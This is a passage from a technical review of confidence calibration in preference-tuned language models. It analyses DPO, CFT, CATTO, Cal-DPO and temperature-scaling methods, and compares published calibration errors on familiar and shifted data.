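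The random wrong labels do make it possible to work out what DPO aims at. Let $q_i$ be the true probability that option $i$ is correct. In pairs of options $i$ and $j$, the share in which $i$ wins is $q_i/(q_i+q_j)$, which is a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log q_i$. The ideal DPO policy is therefore

$$\pi_i\propto\pi_{\text{ref},i}\;q_i^{1/\beta}.$$

Xie and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$, so the policy's answer probabilities depend on the true probabilities raised to the twentieth power. If two options have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference model rates them equally likely, the policy gives the first a probability of 0.9997, whereas supervised training aims for 0.6. A focal term with $\gamma=2$ would lower the power from 20 to about 7 and the first option's probability to 0.95. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would lower the power to 1 and, with the same reference model, make the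 answer perfectly calibrated.

So DPO can have complete information about which answers are correct and still aim at the wrong answer probability.

### Preference collapse and calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain the overconfidence of tuned models by preference collapse. After training on a pair, they argue, the model's probability for the preferred response, as a share of the pair's total, ends up higher than the share of people who prefer it:

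$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)}>P(y_w\succ y_l).$$

The measurements suggest that the overconfidence a model learns in preference tuning carries over to choices it did not see in training. Given a multiple-choice question, the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

DPO's preference probability depends on $\beta$ and the reference model as well as the ratio in this inequality, so collapse can happen even when the preference probability is exactly right. For example, if $\beta=0.1$, the true preference is 0.7 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the ideal ratio is 0.9998. By the same arithmetic, a focal term should reduce collapse and a positive polynomial coefficient should increase it.

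The second half of the account, that collapse on chat responses spreads to the answer letters in multiple-choice exams, is harder to establish. DPO and RLHF models are overconfident on these exams, which collapse would explain, but there could also be other causes, such as reward models giving higher scores to confident wording. A direct test would measure collapse on chat responses and overconfidence on exam questions in the same models while varying $\beta$, and check whether they rise together.

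Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is simple. They take the finished model and train it further on questions with known answers, using cross-entropy on the correct letter:

$$L_{\text{CFT}}=-\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

CFT applies the supervised loss from the previous experiment after preference tuning. A second version, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the words of the question, which raises accuracy, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. RCFT sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and penalises the squared difference between the model's top probability and that accuracy. For a bin with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, the target probability is 0.7.

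The training set had 3,000 questions from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), and the test set had 2,000 other questions from the same mixture. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | DPO or RLHF | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
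| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

CFT raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points, and RCFT by 17 to 23. Win rates on chat benchmarks changed little, so the extra training doesn't seem to have undone the preference tuning.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues connect the difference between the two versions to a theoretical limit they call critical accuracy, the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. This can't be a hard limit if the model can represent any distribution, as they assume in their theorems. A model that is right 83 per cent of the time could give every answer a confidence of 0.83 and have an ECE of zero. The trade-off they observed is better understood as a difficulty of training. When they trained with only the penalty, the model drifted to random guessing, with near-zero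 ECE and 25 per cent accuracy, which shows the danger of pursuing ECE alone.

The CFT results also failed to replicate in a later paper, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped develop CFT, reran it on the same four models with a similar mixture of questions. The ECE was about 24 on all four, compared with 2.4 to 6.5 in the original. The settings differed, including the batch size (16 instead of 2), and it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

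Overfitting is the likely cause of the Tulu model's high expected calibration error (ECE). The model was right 71.7 per cent of the time with an ECE of 24.1, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96 per cent. It was trained with cross-entropy for five passes over 2,000 questions with one right answer each, and this kind of training tends to push confidence too high.

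CFT is therefore a natural place to try a focal term on the answer itself. The focal factor adds one multiplication per example to the training that Xiao, Hou and colleagues were already doing, though they set focal loss aside as too computationally demanding for language models.

### CATTO

CFT repairs a model after preference tuning. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, tried to prevent the damage by adding a calibration term to the DPO loss. At each token, let $c$ be the model's highest probability for any token. Let $m$ be its probability for the token that comes next in the training text, minus its highest probability for any other. The method estimates the chance that the model's prediction is correct as $\tilde z=\sigma(m)$ and averages the following term over the tokens of a response:

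$$L_{\text{cal}}=\tilde z\,(1-c)+(1-\tilde z)\,c.$$

The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\bigl[L_{\text{cal}}(y_w)+L_{\text{cal}}(y_l)\bigr],$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. For the rejected response, $1-\tilde z$ replaces $\tilde z$.

The calibration term is not a proper loss because, for a fixed $\tilde z$, it is linear in $c$ and so has its minimum at one end of $c$'s range. It is the absolute loss, the same expression that the polynomial term adds to cross-entropy, but applied to token probabilities.

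Parikh and colleagues state in an appendix that the loss is lowest at $c=\tilde z$. They also acknowledge there that absolute loss on right-or-wrong outcomes pushes confidence to 0 or 1, and argue that their continuous estimate avoids this. But their proof is about $|c-\tilde z|$, which is zero at $c=\tilde z$, and they train with a different function. Their argument is further weakened because $\tilde z$ changes with the model. With two options, the expected loss term for the preferred response is lowest at full confidence whenever the model is right more than half the time.

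The term has the opposite effect in the rejected response, where it lowers confidence in tokens the model would have predicted. The net effect is hard to derive, so the experiments matter more than usual.

Those experiments used Qwen3 4B. For each question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote several chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer label. Responses with the correct label were preferred and those with a wrong label were rejected, so the preferences again track correctness. The table gives accuracy and ECE for models trained and tested on the same dataset, averaged over five seeds.

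| Method | Reward Bench 2 | SNLI | ANLI | TLDR | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (SFT) | 62.9 / 21.7 | 72.4 / 25.2 | 71.2 / 24.7 | 62.2 / 28.1 | 72.4 / 25.8 |
| SFT, temperature scaling | 60.2 / 20.5 | 74.5 / 24.5 | 72.4 / 24.0 | 61.3 / 27.8 | 70.5 / 24.3 |
| SFT, label smoothing | 63.9 / 16.2 | 73.2 / 21.4 | 71.9 / 15.8 | 62.8 / 27.7 | 70.9 / 42.2 |
| DPO | 65.4 / 19.4 | 75.4 / 26.7 | 72.0 / 24.7 | 63.9 / 28.5 | 73.4 / 25.9 |
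| DPO, then RCFT | 64.6 / 15.3 | 72.1 / 22.9 | 72.1 / 23.7 | 63.7 / 27.6 | 73.5 / 24.8 |
| DPO with cross-entropy to $\tilde z$ | 60.2 / 15.8 | 76.9 / 20.3 | 72.2 / 24.2 | 64.7 / 26.7 | 73.4 / 23.9 |
| DPO with CATTO | 64.1 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 19.1 | 72.5 / 22.5 | 64.3 / 26.0 | 73.1 / 23.3 |

(SNLI and ANLI ask whether one sentence follows from another. Reward Bench 2 and TLDR ask which response or summary people preferred.)

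DPO had very little effect on calibration in Parikh and colleagues' data, although they introduce it as a cause of severe miscalibration. It raised the ECE by 1.6 points on SNLI and by less than half a point on three other datasets, and lowered it by 2.3 points on Reward Bench 2. All of these changes are smaller than the spread between seeds. The models were already badly calibrated before DPO.

The supervised model was probably poorly calibrated because it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It was right on 72 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions with an ECE of 26, so its average confidence was about 98 per cent if it was overconfident throughout. Once a model has written an argument for option B, it is almost certain to answer B. The probability of the label therefore mostly reflects whether it fits the argument, and hardly reflects whether the argument is right. *Trained on Tokens,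 Calibrated on Concepts* limits its prediction of good calibration to answers given without such reasoning.

Label smoothing beat DPO with CATTO on ANLI and helped on Reward Bench 2 and SNLI, but on CommonsenseQA it raised the ECE from 25.8 to 42.2. With an accuracy of 70.9 per cent, even total certainty would give an ECE of only 29.1, so the model must have been underconfident on many questions. It is unclear why a smoothing of 0.1 would have so large an effect on one dataset.

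Temperature scaling did worse in Parikh and colleagues' study than in almost any other. It also changed the accuracy, which ordinary temperature scaling can't do. They applied the temperature while sampling the whole response, so it altered the reasoning as well as the final probability. Their result is therefore not a fair test of the standard method.

CATTO's ECE was 2.2 to 7.6 points lower than DPO's across the five datasets, and CATTO kept an advantage when the test questions came from other datasets. Only the gain on SNLI is much larger than the variation between seeds.

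Plain DPO also trained for longer. It ran for six epochs, whereas CATTO ran for two on only 500 preference pairs, and Parikh and colleagues note that CATTO works best when they limit both epochs and pairs. Shorter training alone gives confidence less time to grow. The version with cross-entropy to $\tilde z$ also used 500 pairs, and its ECE was within 1.7 points of CATTO's on all five datasets in the table, although the gap was much wider in some tests on unfamiliar data. The two terms have quite different minima. When the model predicts a token correctly and with certainty, $\tilde z$ is only 0.73, so the cross-entropy version pulls confidence down while the linear one pushes it up. Their similar results on familiar data suggest that the reduced training accounts for part of the improvement in calibration there. Running plain DPO on 500 pairs for two epochs would show how much.

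### Cal-DPO and the scale of rewards

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind CFT, use "calibration" in another sense in *Cal-DPO*. They call an implicit reward calibrated if the log-ratio $\log\rho(y)$ equals the true reward divided by $\beta$. They say explicitly that they are not matching confidence to the chance of being correct.

Since the true rewards are usually unknown, they assign $1/2$ to every preferred response and $-1/2$ to every rejected one. They then add two squared penalties to a DPO loss without its factor of $\beta$:

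$$\Bigl(\log\rho(y_w)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\log\rho(y_l)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2.$$

Cal-DPO addresses likelihood displacement directly by giving each log-ratio its own target. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of preferred responses fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO.

The targets are reasonable for long responses but not for one-letter answers. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response should become $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as under the reference model, which is a small change per token in a long response. But if the reference model gives a preferred letter a probability of 0.4, that probability can't grow more than 2.5-fold, so the first penalty keeps pushing it upwards. The second penalty pushes the other letter towards being 148 times less likely. With two options, the result is an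 answer probability of about 0.996, however hard the question is. Fixing the absolute likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee calibrated answers, and at this scale it makes them overconfident.

### Learning a temperature instead

Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, but if a pretrained model is well calibrated, its confidence might replace those answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduced DACA, which fits a temperature so that the tuned model's confidence matches a pretrained model's, using only questions on which the two agree. When they disagree, the pretrained model gives the tuned model's answer a low probability even if that answer is right, so matching that probability would make the tuned model underconfident. On medical questions, DACA cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B after supervised tuning and DPO from 25.2 to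 5.4. It also cut the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2 to 7.0, with the much smaller Gemma-3 12B as the reference.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the questions on which the models disagree. Its method, Dual-Align, extracts a provisional answer at each layer of both models. On disputed questions, the two models usually stay close through the early layers and then diverge suddenly. From that layer on, Dual-Align measures how evenly each model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers, and seeks a temperature that makes the two spreads similar. The more abrupt the divergence, the more weight this criterion gets relative to matching the final probabilities. The method still produces a single temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

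| ECE on MMLU | Before | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Dual-Align calibrates models nearly as well as methods that use labels. Luo and colleagues also found that it reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B models trained with DPO, GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. They have weaker evidence for their claim that finding the layer separately for each question is much better than any fixed choice. Starting at a fixed layer three quarters of the way up gave an ECE of 2.8, while finding the layer for each question gave 2.4 in the same test and 2.9 in their main results.

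The last column is the most informative. If dividing the scores by a single number removes most of the error, post-training must have mainly stretched the scores and distorted their relative sizes less. The formula for ideal DPO also predicts stretching. If the reference model is calibrated and preferences track correctness, the tuned policy is proportional to $q_i^{1+1/\beta}$, and dividing its scores by $1+1/\beta$ recovers the correct probabilities exactly.

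A temperature fitted on one set of questions may not suit another, and this is what Jin and colleagues wanted to fix. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and offset $l_y$ inside the training loss:

$$f(y\mid x)\propto e^{z_y/\tau_y+l_y}.$$

CALM trains at two levels. The lower level fits the model's weights by cross-entropy for given temperatures and offsets. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and offsets to make the predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, without using the answers. Exact optimisation would need second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM takes a few ordinary gradient steps and uses their progress to estimate how far the weights are from their optimum.

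Focal loss also rescales the scores before applying a proper loss. With both methods, higher entropy helps an overconfident model but harms an underconfident one, and the entropy alone can't be used to decide how far to raise it. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy reasonable, so their tuning still relied on answer labels.

| ECE, trained and tested on the same mixture | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | CALM |
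|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Tulu | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.9 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 23.7 | 8.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 19.0 | 24.5 | 25.3 |

On familiar questions, plain temperature scaling beat CALM on every model. When Jin and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions, CALM had the lowest ECE on three of the four models, at 10.5 for Tulu, 3.8 for Vicuna and 8.2 for Mistral. But it also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8 to 51.6 per cent.

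### Correctness labels and preference labels

CFT applies cross-entropy to the probability the model gives an answer, using a label for whether the answer is correct. Focal and polynomial terms on preference pairs change how strongly training separates the two responses. These terms use no information about correctness except what the preferences happen to contain, and they affect the answer probability only through DPO's ratio of policy to reference probabilities.

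The difference is large in the two-answer example from the analysis of DPO, where the reference model gives the first answer 0.7, it is correct 70 per cent of the time and 70 per cent of annotators prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal DPO ended at an answer probability of 0.9999, and the focal term with $\gamma=2$ brought this down only to 0.98. Suppose one instead adds cross-entropy on the correct answer to plain DPO, with weight $w$. If $s$ is the policy's score difference between the answers and $s_0$ the reference model's, the combined loss is lowest where

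$$\beta\bigl[\sigma(\beta(s-s_0))-0.7\bigr]+w\bigl[\sigma(s)-0.7\bigr]=0.$$

With $w=1$ the answer probability is 0.72, and with $w=0.1$ it is 0.87. The correctness term easily outweighs the DPO term because DPO's gradient with respect to the scores is multiplied by $\beta$, which is small. A stronger focal term would bring the answer probability back towards the reference model's 0.7, but no further. If the reference model had been miscalibrated, weakening the preference loss would not correct it.

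None of the studies in this section compared a focal or polynomial preference loss with a loss term that uses correctness labels. The work on FocalPO and Poly-DPO measured the quality of responses, not the calibration of answers. A fair comparison would start each run from the same model and use the same pairs and number of steps. Based on the evidence from Dual-Align and CALM, fitting a temperature might remove much of the difference between losses, at least on familiar questions.

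Only some requests to language models, such as mathematics problems and exam questions, have known answers that can serve as correctness labels. Nearly all the measurements above come from multiple-choice questions or short factual answers. For open-ended requests, such as writing a poem or advising on a difficult letter, developers have only preferences to train on, and "the probability of being right" may not have a clear meaning.

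## Tests under distribution shift

Temperature scaling removed much of the overconfidence in the measurements above, but mostly on test questions that resembled the ones used to fit the temperature. Distribution shift occurs when a model is given data unlike the data used to train or calibrate it. Shift usually lowers accuracy, and the model stays calibrated only if its confidence falls with it. ECE values are again in per cent.

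### Why good calibration may not transfer

Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.8 on every pair, and ranks 90 per cent of easy pairs and 70 per cent of hard pairs correctly. If half the pairs are hard, its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, so its ECE is zero and the best temperature is 1. If the share of hard pairs then rises to four fifths, accuracy drops to 74 per cent and the model is 6 points overconfident, although its output for each pair has not changed.

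A model that gave 0.9 to easy pairs and 0.7 to hard ones would have stayed calibrated under any mixture of the two. Wang and colleagues found that label smoothing blurs the distinction between easy and hard pairs. A loss that does this can therefore make calibration less robust to distribution shift, even if ECE on familiar data is very low.

Other shifts lower accuracy on the pairs themselves. For a reward model, either the prompts or the responses can shift. A prompt shift occurs when, for example, the training prompts were small talk but people ask about tax law. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the answers. Preference tuning itself causes response shift. The reward model learns from an earlier model's responses, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, including some unlike any in the training pairs. DPO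 has a similar problem, because its pairs stay fixed while the policy moves away from the model that wrote them.

*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software engineering agents, shows that a calibration error multiplies the policy's gradient in this training. If the reward model gives 0.7 to attempts that succeed 40 per cent of the time, the policy learns from a reward that is 0.3 too high. Adding the same error to every reward would leave the expected gradient unchanged. Errors that differ between responses are harmful because they move the policy towards the responses with the most inflated scores.

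Such errors depend on which model wrote the response. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer, consistently overestimate success, especially when weaker models wrote the solutions. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models overvalue the responses of some language models compared with votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. A correction fitted on two models also improved agreement with human votes on models not used in the fitting, so part of the error seems to be systematic.

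People's preferences can change too. In simulations in *PEARL* (2026), the calibration error of a reward model without updates grew with the severity of the change. The observed reward settled near 0.55 whatever the model predicted. Predictions near 0.5 are then the least wrong, but only new labels can make them informative again.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

The classic measurements are from image classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, corrupted test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested a model on Criteo, a dataset for predicting ad clicks, after replacing some input features with random ones. The table gives the median ECE, then the upper quartile, over the shifted versions of each dataset.

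| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

On images, temperature scaling was still better than no scaling, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption got stronger. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better, probably because those predictions differ more on unfamiliar images, which lowers the confidence of the average, whereas temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every image.

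Criteo is the closest of these tasks to preference data, because it has two classes and the model saw the training data only once. Temperature scaling made calibration worse there, and the published median cross-entropy rose from 0.79 to 0.83. Dividing the scores by a number above 1 can't raise a cross-entropy that is already above 0.69, the value for predicting 0.5 every time, so the fitted temperature must have been below 1. The click model was underconfident on familiar data, so scaling made its predictions more confident, and they became overconfident under the shift.

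The same could happen to a model trained with a focal term. The two-class sentiment classifier trained with $\gamma=3$ needed a temperature of 0.5, which doubles its scores. This recalibration removes the classifier's underconfidence, which is an error on familiar reviews but might be useful on unfamiliar ones.

Ovadia and colleagues tested neither focal loss nor label smoothing. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* includes a shift test of both, but the test measures discrimination instead of calibration. It measures whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 make higher-entropy predictions on photographed house numbers, or on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, than on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

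| AUROC, per cent | House numbers, ResNet-110 | House numbers, Wide ResNet | Noise, ResNet-110 | Noise, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7 | 96.8 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Label smoothing | 68.7 | 84.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Brier loss | 94.8 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| Focal, $\gamma=3$ | 96.7 | 98.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Focal schedule | 90.8 | 98.3 | 85.1 | 87.1 |

Focal loss did well, label smoothing did badly, and temperature scaling changed these numbers by at most 2.4 points. With two classes, temperature scaling would not change them at all, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the entropies. The size of focal loss's advantage is uncertain because cross-entropy's result on house numbers differs by 35 points between two networks, and each figure comes from a single training run.

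Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, measured ECE under shift. Their method trains a network with label smoothing and repeatedly adjusts how much smoothing each class gets, using the gradient of a differentiable approximation to ECE on separate validation images. In one version, they corrupted the validation images but trained the network on clean ones. They tested a ResNet-18 on 22 held-out combinations of corruption type and strength.

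| ECE on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCE | 4.4 | 21.8 | 79.7 |
| Focal schedule | 2.2 | 11.3 | 58.1 |
| Learned smoothing, tuned on clean images | 1.4 | 13.8 | 58.9 |
| Learned smoothing, tuned on corrupted images | – | 9.4 | 40.5 |

Learned smoothing gave better calibration than the focal schedule on clean images but worse calibration on corrupted ones. After tuning on corrupted images, learned smoothing did better on held-back corruptions as well. The tuning had chosen stronger smoothing, which makes the network less confident in advance. But the held-back corruptions were similar to some of those used for tuning, which included other kinds of blur and noise, so the gain might be smaller on an unanticipated shift.

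### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the effects of shifts in prompts from those of shifts in responses. They tested a reward model built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, on pairs of summaries, with the text to summarise as the prompt. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

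| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 | 86.8 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 | 81.1 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 | 85.7 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 | 84.2 |

The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, translating the prompts lowered confidence by about 6 points and accuracy by only 2, so calibration improved. Translating the responses lowered confidence by only 1 point but accuracy by almost 7. This second result is more worrying because preference tuning creates response shift.

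LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them control the size of the shift. With slight garbling, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the ECE rose. As the garbling got worse, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and calibration ended up better than on the original summaries. But when both responses are nearly random words, a reward model that gives about 0.5 to each is well calibrated but useless, and the original labels may no longer apply. Results on the translated responses were similar to those on lightly garbled ones, with about 15 per cent of words changed.

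Even random prompts changed accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model apparently based its scores largely on the summaries' own qualities and little on the text they summarised. That would explain why translating the prompts had little effect, and it suggests that a reward model that relies more on the prompt could be more sensitive to prompt shift. Results from one small model on one task can't show which kind of shift is worse in general.

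Newer reward models seem to stay better calibrated under distribution shift. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the uncertainty of reward models, mainly with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It trained the models for one epoch on UltraFeedback, Skywork or Tulu 3 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, so both prompts and responses changed. The ECE mostly stayed below 10, partly because *RewardUQ* excluded settings with an ECE above 5 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. A model can therefore be well calibrated on familiar data and still have an ECE several points higher under a moderate shift.

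The comparison includes DPO models scored by their implicit rewards, and their calibration was similar. Their $\beta$ was set by search to 0.01, the lowest value tested. A small $\beta$ keeps preference probabilities moderate even when the policy has moved far from the reference model, so this good result is little evidence that their answer probabilities are well calibrated.

Some recent reward models are less well calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7 on RewardBench for a baseline using Qwen-2.5-32B, and 10.6 and 5.2 for two versions of a model that predicts a probability for each quality rating. These figures measure calibration in judging whether a response is bad, normal or good, so they aren't comparable with the ECE of a preference probability. Accuracy also rose from 70 to 91 per cent, which would by itself lower the ECE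 of an overconfident model.

The subject of the prompts may also matter. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks quality less closely in mathematics because one small slip can ruin a solution, whereas safety and relevance are matters of degree. In *Know What You Don't Know*, the baseline methods for recalibrating process reward models did poorly on competition mathematics problems from outside the data used to fit them.

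An alternative is to detect shift and distrust the reward model when it occurs. LeVine and colleagues did this with a score that depends on the overall level of the two rewards. Its AUROC was 0.73 for distinguishing translated responses from English ones and 0.63 for translated prompts. Preference losses don't constrain that overall level, so adding a focal or polynomial term doesn't directly control the score.

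### Language models trained on one exam and tested elsewhere

The most relevant test for tuned policies is by Parikh and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 4B on MMLU and tested it on five other datasets. They added a calibration term called CATTO to DPO, but applied temperature scaling and label smoothing to the supervised model, without DPO.

| ECE after training on MMLU | Reward Bench 2 | SNLI | ANLI | TLDR | CommonsenseQA |
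|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (SFT) | 39.8 | 18.5 | 17.4 | 33.5 | 19.9 |
| SFT, temperature scaling | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 27.6 |
| SFT, label smoothing | 36.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 31.6 | 18.4 |
| DPO | 40.6 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 23.1 |
| DPO, then RCFT | 35.0 | 30.6 | 22.9 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| DPO with cross-entropy to $\tilde z$ | 33.7 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 32.5 | 19.3 |
| DPO with CATTO | 30.2 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 31.2 | 17.6 |

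CATTO had the lowest ECE on all five datasets, but plain label smoothing came within a point of it on four of them. Temperature scaling raised the ECE on the same four, most sharply on SNLI and ANLI.

These models could barely do the tasks. The supervised model got 36 per cent right on SNLI and 31 per cent on ANLI, where guessing among three labels would give 33. On Reward Bench 2 it got 11 per cent, where guessing among the usual four responses would give 25. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to produce a valid label. Its ECE on SNLI was still lower than the 25.2 it reached after training on SNLI. By the same addition as before, its average confidence was about 55 per cent after training on MMLU and 98 per cent after training on SNLI. As with LeVine and colleagues' badly garbled summaries, confidence had fallen closer to a very low accuracy.

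The failure of temperature scaling is also hard to interpret. On SNLI the implied confidence rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Softening a fixed set of scores can't raise confidence, so either the temperature was below 1, as on Criteo, or the altered sampling changed the reasoning that preceded the label. Accuracy on Reward Bench 2 doubled to 22 per cent, which suggests that the sampling was responsible. As with the tests on familiar data, this is not a fair test of standard temperature scaling.

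### Predictions for focal and polynomial losses

None of these experiments changed the preference loss and then measured calibration under shift. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so overconfidence after a shift equals overconfidence before it, plus the fall in accuracy, minus the fall in confidence. A loss can therefore help by reducing overconfidence before the shift or by making confidence fall further on unfamiliar data.

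On pairs with a true preference of 0.70, the reward model from the classifier comparison that overfits as much as BERT did gives 0.77 with cross-entropy and 0.61 with a focal term of $\gamma=2$. For the polynomial term with $\varepsilon=8$, this example uses the target of 0.92 and ignores overfitting. It then assumes that a response shift lowers the true preference to 0.60 and leaves confidence unchanged.

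| Loss | Preference probability | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.77 | +7 | +17 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 0.61 | −9 | +1 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=8$ | 0.92 | +22 | +32 |
| Any of these, with a temperature fitted before the shift | 0.70 | 0 | +10 |

The focal model looks robust here only because it was underconfident before the shift. A shift towards easier pairs would make it look worse than the cross-entropy model. After temperature scaling, the models trained with the three losses are equally well calibrated both before and after the shift.

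With two classes, the focal term acts much like a fixed temperature, so a fitted temperature should remove most of the difference from cross-entropy on unfamiliar pairs as well, provided that overfitting inflates the scores equally under both losses. A large positive $\varepsilon$ should leave a reward model overconfident on contested pairs under most shifts, because its training target is overconfident and confidence would have to fall much further than accuracy to offset that. Both predictions follow from the mathematics if those conditions hold.

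The losses should also affect the size of the shift. In models that approach their targets, the focal term's smaller gaps should make the policy less likely to write responses unlike those in the training pairs, and the larger gaps with $\varepsilon=8$ should make such responses more likely.

A focal term may make confidence fall further on unfamiliar responses, but this is a guess. The image experiments on entropy suggest it, though they involve ten classes and long training. The opposite is also possible, since focal loss moves the scores closer together and could make easy and hard pairs more difficult to distinguish. The success of label smoothing on MMLU does not imply that smoothed preference labels would do the same, because Parikh and colleagues smoothed the targets for the tokens of correct responses, whereas smoothing in DPO changes only the target for a preference probability.

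The same study suggests how much a focal term could improve the calibration of answer probabilities. Depending on the dataset, DPO's ECE was between 0.8 points lower and 5.9 points higher than that of the supervised model it started from. A weaker preference loss leaves the policy nearer to that model. If a focal term only moves the policy part of the way back toward it, the term could lower ECE by at most about 6 points on these tests, and would not lower it on SNLI.

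A direct experiment would train reward models from one base model on the same pairs, with cross-entropy, label smoothing, several values of $\gamma$ and both signs of $\varepsilon$, using several seeds for each. One test set would combine new prompts with responses from familiar models. Another would keep the prompts and take responses from successive checkpoints of a policy in training, so that the shift grows in known steps. Several people would judge each pair, since the shift may change how often they agree. The researchers would fit temperatures on familiar pairs only, then report accuracy and average confidence separately, along with the ECE and Brier score. If the focal term's advantage disappears after temperature scaling, it came only from lower initial confidence. If confidence falls more steeply across checkpoints than under cross-entropy with the same temperature correction, the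 term has made the reward model better at detecting unfamiliar responses. DPO would need the same comparison with $\beta$ matched, for instance plain DPO at $\beta = 0.27$ against DPO with the focal term at $\beta = 0.1$.

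## Tests of stated confidence and refusal

Users judge a chatbot's confidence by what it writes, which may include a percentage, a hedge such as "I think", an admission that it doesn't know, or a refusal. Preference tuning affects all of these because annotators and reward models compare whole responses, including the words that express confidence. No published experiment appears to have measured any of them in a model tuned with a focal or polynomial preference loss. The experiments below used other losses, so their implications for these two terms are inferred from the mathematics. ECE values are in per cent.

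### Reward models prefer confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. (This is not the team behind PolyLoss.) On CommonsenseQA, models tuned with DPO or with PPO, the older reinforcement learning method, mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale. The same models' ratings were more spread out before this tuning.

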